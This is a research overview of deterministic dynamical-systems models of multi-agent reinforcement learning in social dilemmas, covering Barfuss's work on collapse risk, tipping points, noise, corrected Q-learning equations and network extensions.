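- Below 0.671 it is a tragedy of the commons, where only mutual defection is stable.
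- Between 0.671 and 0.911 it is a coordination problem with two stable outcomes.
- Above 0.911 it is a "comedy", where cooperating pays whatever the partner does.

These agents cooperate without any reciprocity. They cannot punish a defector, and it is the threat of collapse itself that keeps them cooperating.

According to Barfuss, in *On Caring for the Future under Risk of Collapse*, patience matters only if the collapse is severe enough and distant enough in time. Under the formula, if a single defection carried more than a 25% risk of collapse, the immediate loss of 8 would deter even agents with no interest in the future. And if the environment recovered within two rounds on average, $H$ would never exceed 2, so even the most patient agents would defect.

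Cooperation is much harder to sustain in larger groups. A summary of the 2020 paper, Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, reports that in large groups the critical impact of collapse, divided by the number of actors, approaches a fixed value. The critical impact therefore has to grow in proportion to the group, because each member has less influence on the risk. At a discount factor of 0.75, two agents can sustain cooperation if a collapse leaves each with about −3.6 per round or worse. For 100 agents, with the other parameters unchanged, the figure is about −630. The productivity of the common pot hardly matters at that size, since the figure would still be about −610 if the pot tripled instead of growing by a fifth. This is discouraging for a model of planetary cooperation, although real countries differ far more in size and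 influence than these agents do.

The 2020 condition shows when cooperation is stable, but not whether agents will learn it. In 2025, Barfuss and colleagues simulated two actor-critic agents from 250 random starting points at each of 31 discount factors. They report that the agents always learned to defect at discount factors below about 0.7 and to cooperate above about 0.85, with either outcome possible in between. These thresholds are approximate, since two agents that both begin at 10% cooperation still learn to defect at 0.85.

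The basins of attraction shift gradually as the agents become more patient. The equations give the following dividing lines for two agents that start with equal probabilities of cooperating.

| Discount factor | Initial cooperation needed to learn cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 85% |
| 0.75 | 61% |
| 0.80 | 40% |
| 0.85 | 21% |
| 0.90 | 4% |

When agents start at different levels of cooperation, the border between the two basins of attraction is a curve, called the separatrix, through the square of possible joint strategies. At a discount factor of 0.75, Barfuss started one agent at 95% cooperation and varied the second agent's starting level. Both agents ended up defecting when the second agent started at 16.47584%, and both ended up cooperating when it started at 16.47587%.

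Two such runs stay close together as they follow the separatrix to a saddle point, where both agents cooperate about 61% of the time. A saddle point attracts joint strategies along the separatrix but repels them to either side. The agents seem to have settled after about 180 steps and barely change for more than 200 steps, so a researcher who stopped at step 300 would wrongly report a stable compromise. One pair then moves toward cooperation and the other toward defection.

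This delay is an example of critical slowing down, the tendency of a system to change more slowly near a tipping point. Close to the saddle point, cooperating and defecting are worth almost the same, so the agents have little reason to change. Agents that started near the separatrix took about ten times as long to learn as those that started near full cooperation, and about four times as long as those that started near full defection.

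Barfuss and colleagues also found a slowdown when they varied the discount factor. Learning at around 0.75 took about twice as long as at low discount factors and ten times as long as at high ones. The comparison with high discount factors exaggerates the effect because the simulation code leaves out the factor $1-\gamma$. Rewards therefore count 25 times as much at 0.99 as at 0.75, which speeds up learning for reasons unrelated to tipping. Barfuss and colleagues suggest that such a slowdown could serve as an early warning of a transition, as it does in research on ecosystems, but they do not test this.

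Their last experiment changed the discount factor while the agents kept learning. It used SARSA agents because the choices of actor-critic agents become too close to certain to change. As the discount factor rose from 0.6 in steps of 0.005, the agents kept defecting until about 0.83 and then switched to cooperation. As it fell again, they kept cooperating until about 0.7. This is hysteresis, which means that the state of a system depends on its history as well as on present conditions. At 0.75, the agents cooperate if they were recently more patient and defect if they were recently less so. In this model, a temporary rise in concern for the future can produce lasting cooperation, provided that concern does not fall too far afterward.

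The width of the gap depends on how much the agents explore. Without exploration, the two switches would occur at 0.671 and 0.911, the limits of stability. Barfuss set the choice intensity to 60 by trial and error. At that setting, agents in the defecting outcome still cooperate about 6% of the time just before they tip, which is enough to lower the upward switch from 0.911 to about 0.83.

### Agents that misread the state

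So far the agents have always known which state they are in, but *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty* (Barfuss and Mann, 2021) drops that assumption. Its agents receive an observation that may be wrong or incomplete and treat it as the true state. The equations then average over the states that could have produced each observation, weighted by Bayes's rule, though the agents do not make this calculation themselves.

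To study cooperation, Barfuss and Mann had two agents play either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a stag hunt in each round, with equal probability. In a stag hunt, cooperating is the better choice if the partner cooperates. Barfuss and Mann varied the chance of mistaking one game for the other from 0 to 50% and ran 100 random starts at each level.

With perfect perception, the agents defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and usually cooperate in the Stag Hunt, for an average reward of about 2. A little noise lowers their reward, because they sometimes defect in the Stag Hunt by mistake. But above a critical noise level, cooperating in both games becomes stable and gives each agent 5. They can still end up defecting in both, for a reward of 0.

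Ignorance helps because agents that cannot tell the games apart have to treat them alike, so they can no longer cooperate in the stag hunt and defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating in both is stable if an agent would lose more by defecting in the stag hunt than it would gain by defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With other payoffs, the same ignorance could leave them with mutual defection. Game theorists already knew that such equilibria exist, and Barfuss and Mann added that learning agents can reach them.

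The benefit disappears when only one agent perceives poorly. At high noise, that agent learns to cooperate in both games, while its well-informed partner defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma and earns more than 5. Each agent therefore has an incentive to perceive more accurately than the other. Barfuss and Mann infer that useful ignorance is unlikely to evolve among competitors and may need an outside authority that controls information. The planetary commons has no such authority, so useful ignorance would be hard to apply there.

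Poor perception also had mixed effects in the other small environments. It stabilized learning in Matching Pennies when the agents could not tell the two states apart at all, but not at a 25% error rate. In another task, a single agent earned a reward by moving back and forth between two states. When it could not tell them apart and explored little, it fell into a cycle of staying in one state and then the other, with an average reward of about −1. The deterministic limit contributes to this failure because the agent gathers unlimited bad experience between updates, so the one good move between states has no effect on what it learns. Letting the agent remember its last action solved the problem within two steps.

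The gains were small when a single agent harvested a renewable resource with six to nine stock levels. Barfuss and Mann tried every way of merging neighboring levels into one observation. Most groupings shortened learning, typically by about 10%, but also lowered the final reward. A few raised the final reward by about 1%. Nine levels can be grouped in 256 ways, so chance may explain part of the best groupings' advantage.

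## How well do the equations describe actual learners, and who has built on them?

The deterministic equations closely match agents that gather several thousand experiences before each change of strategy, at least in small games where learning can lead to only one outcome. They can be badly wrong about agents that learn after every round, and about how often noisy agents reach each outcome when several are possible.

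### What kind of agent the limit describes

Barfuss and colleagues derived the equations from agents that start out knowing nothing about their surroundings or each other. But Barfuss (2021) argues in *Dynamical systems as a level of cognitive analysis of multi-agent learning* that in the limit, where an agent has unlimited experience of one joint strategy, it has in effect a perfect model of its current environment, including how the other agents behave in it. Equivalently, the agent can be pictured as having an infinite memory and averaging over everything stored there.

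The equations fall between game-theoretic equilibrium and ordinary learning algorithms in what they assume agents know. In a game-theoretic equilibrium, agents know the environment perfectly and expect everyone else to be fully rational. An ordinary learning algorithm starts with no model of the environment or the other agents. The agents in the equations know the environment perfectly but respond only to what the others are doing now, without anticipating that the others will learn too. When the strategies of Q-learning agents stop changing, they resemble a quantal response equilibrium, which behavioral economists use to describe people who usually, but not always, pick the better option. The equations could therefore model people, but Barfuss and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the approach still needed development before it could show how cooperation arises from individual cognition.

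Barfuss wrote a batch algorithm to test the interpretation. It keeps two tables of value estimates. The agent chooses its actions from one table, which stays fixed during a batch, and uses the other to estimate the value of its current strategy. In the simplest test, a single agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 0.5 and a risky one with a reward of 1 but a 20% chance of causing a collapse. With a discount factor of 0.9, the safe action is best. Under the equations, an agent that starts by playing safe 20% of the time ends up playing safe almost always. With 50 interactions per batch, the algorithm never learned to play safe in the prosperous state. With 500, it learned to do so but followed a different path from the equations, and with 5,000 it matched them almost perfectly.

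Barfuss found the same improvement in a two-agent version and in Matching Pennies. When the agents' behavior settled, 2,500 interactions per batch were enough for a good match. When it cycled, a good match took 5,000, because small errors carry over from one part of the cycle to the next. The error in the measured rewards falls with the square root of the batch size, so halving it takes a batch four times as large. Errors in the value estimates fall even more slowly.

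Each of these runs had 100 strategy updates, so runs with the largest batches, of 5,000 interactions each, required 500,000 interactions. This is a problem for a theory of sustainability, because no government can try a climate policy 5,000 times before revising it. The perfect-model reading does not require so much experience, but it assumes that governments already know how the climate and other governments will respond.

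### How noise can produce cooperation

Barfuss's four tests could not show whether noise changes where agents end up, because each test had only one outcome the agents could settle into. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied a game with three such outcomes. Two agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and remember what both did in the previous round. In one version, each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator gets −0.2. The agents follow the epsilon-greedy rule, which makes them occasionally choose at random.

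Three strategies can be stable when both agents use them: always defecting, grim trigger, and "win-stay, lose-shift". A win-stay, lose-shift agent cooperates if both agents did the same thing in the previous round, and defects otherwise. After an accidental defection, both agents defect once and then return to cooperation. Under grim trigger, the same accident usually starts a long period of defection, so only win-stay, lose-shift sustains cooperation among agents that explore.

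If agents explore very rarely, win-stay, lose-shift is stable at discount factors above 0.5, because a defector gains 0.5 immediately but loses 1 in the next round, when both defect. More exploration makes cooperation less reliable and so raises the threshold, to 0.60 when agents choose at random 10% of the time and to 0.93 at 30%.

Barfuss and Meylahn then computed how often the deterministic equations lead to this outcome from 250 random starting points, with a discount factor of 0.99. The share peaked at 40–50%, and only when the learning rate and the exploration rate were both below about 0.1. For agents that completely replaced their old estimates at every update, at most one starting strategy pair in 64 led to this outcome across all the games and settings.

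Noisy agents learned to cooperate much more often than the deterministic equations predict. At a learning rate of 0.3, the equations send more than half of all starting points to permanent defection, but over 80% of 1,000 runs with batches of 2,048 or 4,096 interactions ended in win-stay, lose-shift. With many other settings, the share approached 100% after two million rounds. The batch learners needed on the order of 100,000 rounds to reach high cooperation, while agents that learned after every round needed about a million.

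Even a batch of 4,096 is too small to average out chance in this game. When both agents mostly defect and explore 10% of the time, they cooperate simultaneously in only one round in 400. An agent therefore experiences the situation that follows mutual cooperation about ten times per batch, and tries cooperating in it only once every two batches or so, which makes its estimate of what cooperation could lead to very noisy.

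Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that noise drives agents out of all three outcomes, but least often out of win-stay, lose-shift. Geng and colleagues, in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out this kind of escape for a simpler case, a stag hunt without memory. Let $R$ be the payoff for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $T$ for a lone defector and $S$ for a lone cooperator. With batch size $B$ and learning rate $\alpha$, the rates of switching between the two outcomes are roughly

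$$\text{defection to cooperation: } \exp\!\left[-\frac{B\,(S-P)^2}{\alpha\,(R-S)^2}\right] \qquad \text{cooperation to defection: } \exp\!\left[-\frac{B\,(R-T)^2}{\alpha\,(T-P)^2}\right]$$

In their example, $R$ is 4, $T$ is 2, $P$ is 1 and $S$ is 0. At a learning rate of 0.1, the exponents are $-0.625B$ for leaving defection and $-40B$ for leaving cooperation, so agents escape from defection far more easily. Both kinds of escape quickly become rarer as the batch grows. By this formula, doubling the batch from 16 to 32 makes escapes from defection about 22,000 times rarer. In the deterministic limit, agents never escape.

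Noise does not always favor cooperation, though. According to Geng and colleagues, noise favors cooperation in a stag hunt if $R+S$ exceeds $T+P$. In the stag hunt from the pyCRLD documentation, $R+S$ is 0.5 and $T+P$ is 0.8. Noisy agents of this kind would therefore spend more time defecting in that game, even though the deterministic equations show two stable outcomes.

### Learning after every round

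The mismatch is greater for ordinary Q-learning, where an agent updates its value estimate after each interaction, and only for the action it just took. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, trace the mismatch to how often agents update each action's value. In the deterministic limit, every action's value is updated once per step, however rarely the agent chooses that action. Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts had made the same assumption in 2003 without stating it. Kaisers and Tuyls noticed the discrepancy in 2010, but changed the algorithm to fit the equations by giving rarely chosen actions a higher learning rate.

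Goll and colleagues changed the equations instead. For a game with one state, their version is

$$Q_{t+1}(a) = Q_t(a) + \alpha\,x_t(a)\Big[\bar R(a) + \gamma \max_b Q_t(b) - Q_t(a)\Big]$$

The new factor is $x_t(a)$, the probability that the agent chooses action $a$ and so learns about it. With this factor, strategies alone can't describe the learning, because two agents with the same strategy can have higher or lower estimates overall, and this difference affects what they learn next. The discount factor also matters now, although it cancels out of the older equations when there is only one state.

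They tested both versions on a Prisoner's Dilemma without memory, with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. The learning rate was 0.01, the choice intensity 1 and the discount factor 0.8. The older equations predict that both agents settle at about 23% cooperation within a few hundred steps. In one run of the actual algorithm, agents that started at 90% and 70% cooperation seemed to learn full cooperation and sustained it for about two million steps. Cooperation then broke down, and after a phase in which the two agents behaved differently, they oscillated indefinitely. Agents that started at 50% and 48% began to oscillate after about 70,000 steps.

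The cooperation lasts so long because the agents stop learning about defection. As they cooperate, their estimate for cooperating rises toward 15, the value of receiving 3 in every round at this discount factor. Their estimate for defecting stays low because they hardly ever defect, although defecting would bring a higher reward. Agents that start with high estimates for both actions try both and do not get stuck in this way. Goll and colleagues warn that such cooperation can be exploited, and that a researcher could easily mistake it for a stable result.

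The oscillations have a related cause. When one agent mostly defects, its estimate for cooperating goes out of date. By the time the estimate catches up, the other agent's behavior has changed, and the roles reverse. In the corrected equations, 23% cooperation is still a fixed point, but at this choice intensity it is stable only for discount factors up to about 0.75. Above that, agents that differ even slightly end up in a limit cycle. The corrected model reproduces these patterns and their approximate timescales, but it does not predict when a particular run will change.

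Goll and colleagues derived the correction only for games with one state, but the problem is probably wider. Goll's 2026 thesis, *Analysis of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from a Statistical Physics Perspective*, reports the same phenomena in agents that remember the previous round and learn values for joint actions. Geng and colleagues found that epsilon-greedy agents that learn after every round can also get stuck in apparent cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. If the benefit of cooperation is twice its cost, this can happen whenever the agents explore less than about 29% of the time.

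The two sets of equations correspond to the smallest and largest possible batch sizes. In the version that Geng and colleagues use, the factor for a game with one state is $1-(1-x)^B$, the probability that a batch of $B$ interactions contains a given action at least once. This equals $x$ for a batch of one, as in the corrected model, and 1 for an infinite batch, as in the deterministic limit. An action that the agent picks 1% of the time has a factor of 0.01 when the agent learns after every round, 0.63 with a batch of 100, and 0.99 with a batch of 500.

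These results are consistent with the lasting cooperation that Barfuss and Meylahn found. Their agents remember the previous round and can respond to a defection, which makes cooperation worthwhile. In Goll's memoryless game, defecting always earns a higher reward, so cooperation can only be temporary.

### Averages and individual training runs

Engineers often want to know what will happen in a particular training run. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that averaged equations show general trends but can fail to match what individual agents do. They also argue that the 2019 method by Barfuss and colleagues gains predictive power but gives up algorithms that scale to large problems.

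They instead run the actual algorithm and measure the path it takes. They check how widely the agents' parameters scatter in the long run, how quickly similar states move apart, when the agents return to an earlier state, and whether the path resembles a point, a loop or something more complicated. They applied these measures to four two-player games and to Simple Spread, a task in which three agents must cover different landmarks without colliding. The agents were independent deep Q-networks, which estimate values with neural networks.

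In the two-player games, simpler learners with small learning rates roughly followed the replicator equation, but the deep Q-networks sometimes did not. For example, they moved in widening cycles in Matching Pennies, and with epsilon-greedy exploration in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they ended at one of two points.

Rudd-Jones and colleagues nevertheless report that insights from replicator dynamics "generally align" with their findings in the classic games, and they recommend using both approaches. Part of their criticism concerns equations for the average of a whole population, whereas Barfuss's equations follow each agent separately and average only over chance. Their method is also limited because it describes runs that have already taken place. They acknowledge that it does not yet offer formal guarantees about which algorithms will lead to which behavior. It also cannot easily locate a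 saddle point or the border between two basins of attraction, because noisy agents do not stay there.

Noise also makes the measurements harder to interpret. In Matching Pennies, they found a positive Lyapunov exponent of 0.039 and a path with a dimension of 1.15. By their own criteria, both are signs of chaos, but they describe the behavior as cycling. Random differences between runs can look like the sensitivity that defines chaos, and deterministic equations avoid this confusion. The objection is strongest for games with several outcomes, where Barfuss and Meylahn's own results show that averaging can give the wrong odds.

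### From six agents to a hundred

More efficient code could raise pyCRLD's limit of about six agents, but the tables that describe the game soon become too large. With $Z$ states and $N$ agents that have $M$ actions each, a full transition table has $Z \times M^N \times Z$ entries. For two states and two actions, that is 4,096 entries for 10 agents, 4.2 million for 20 and 4.3 billion for 30. Each agent also needs its own reward table of the same size, so the rewards for 30 agents would take up about a terabyte at the standard 8 bytes per number.

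If all agents are interchangeable, only the number of cooperators matters, so the roughly one billion combinations of 30 agents' actions reduce to 31 cases. This shortcut fails when agents differ in their options, rewards or learning, as countries do.

*Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games* (Geng, Barfuss and Chen, AAAI 2026) avoids the table by placing agents in a network. Each agent plays a separate two-player game with each neighbor, and each game has its own state. The equations track how value estimates are distributed across pairs of neighbors instead of following every agent. But an agent's learning depends on its neighbors, theirs depends on their own neighbors, and so on through the whole network. Pair approximation, a technique from statistical physics, cuts off this chain of dependence by assuming that once a neighbor's state is known,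 the original agent gives no further information about that neighbor's other contacts.

A second simplification relies on slow learning. The games change state at a rate that does not depend on the learning rate $\alpha$, while the average change in the estimates is proportional to $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is small, each game therefore reaches its usual mix of states before the strategies have changed much. The noise is then negligible too, because its effect is proportional to $\alpha^2$.

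They tested this on 100 agents on a lattice, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.8. Each pair played a two-state Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 0.5 and raised the partner's by 5 in the prosperous state or 1.2 in the degraded one. Mutual cooperation led to the prosperous state with probability 0.8, and any defection lowered this to 0.3. The predicted curves closely matched the average of ten simulations, which gave nearly identical results, and the agents learned to cooperate in both states. When the benefit was 1.2 in both states, cooperation did not emerge. The simplified equations worked well for learning rates below about 0.001.

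Unlike the 2019 equations, these account for agents updating only the actions they choose. Their size depends on the number of states and actions, and no longer on the number of agents. But they leave out the noise that can move agents from one stable outcome to another. The tests also covered only pairwise games, whereas in a planetary commons every agent affects the same environment.

### Who has built on the work

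*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* is the clearest use of this approach without Barfuss as an author. It is not entirely independent, since two of its seven authors, Yuxin Geng and Xingru Chen, have also published with him. Geng and colleagues combine batch learning with deterministic equations to study several ways of sustaining cooperation. They prove that a joint strategy is stable if any agent would get a lower long-term reward by changing any one of its prescribed actions, so many questions about learning reduce to comparing long-term rewards.

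For example, if agents see each other's reputations with probability $q$, cooperating only with partners in good standing is stable when $\gamma q > c/b$, where $c$ is the cost of cooperating and $b$ is the benefit to the partner. In a public-goods game on a network, the formula allows cooperation only in sufficiently small groups, with a limit of four members for the returns used in the simulations.

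Their network results add to those of Geng, Barfuss and Chen, who found that agents with more neighbors learn faster. More neighbors give an agent more experience per update, which acts like a larger batch. In the later work, agents that began by defecting learned to cooperate sooner when they had fewer neighbors, apparently because the noise in the smaller samples helped them escape defection.

Rudd-Jones and colleagues, by contrast, cite the 2019 equations as an approach whose limits they want to overcome, and do not use them. They also cite Goll's work as evidence that multi-agent training can change abruptly or oscillate.

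The research is also linked to AI safety through its funding. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, supported Barfuss's work on the corrected Q-learning model and the network equations. He also co-wrote *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report led by Lewis Hammond and published in February 2025. Geng, Barfuss and Chen cite that report when they list unstable learning and the complete breakdown of coordination among the open problems of multi-agent learning. They mention language models as a success of reinforcement learning, but their own agents, like those in Barfuss's other studies discussed here, choose among a few actions in a few known states.
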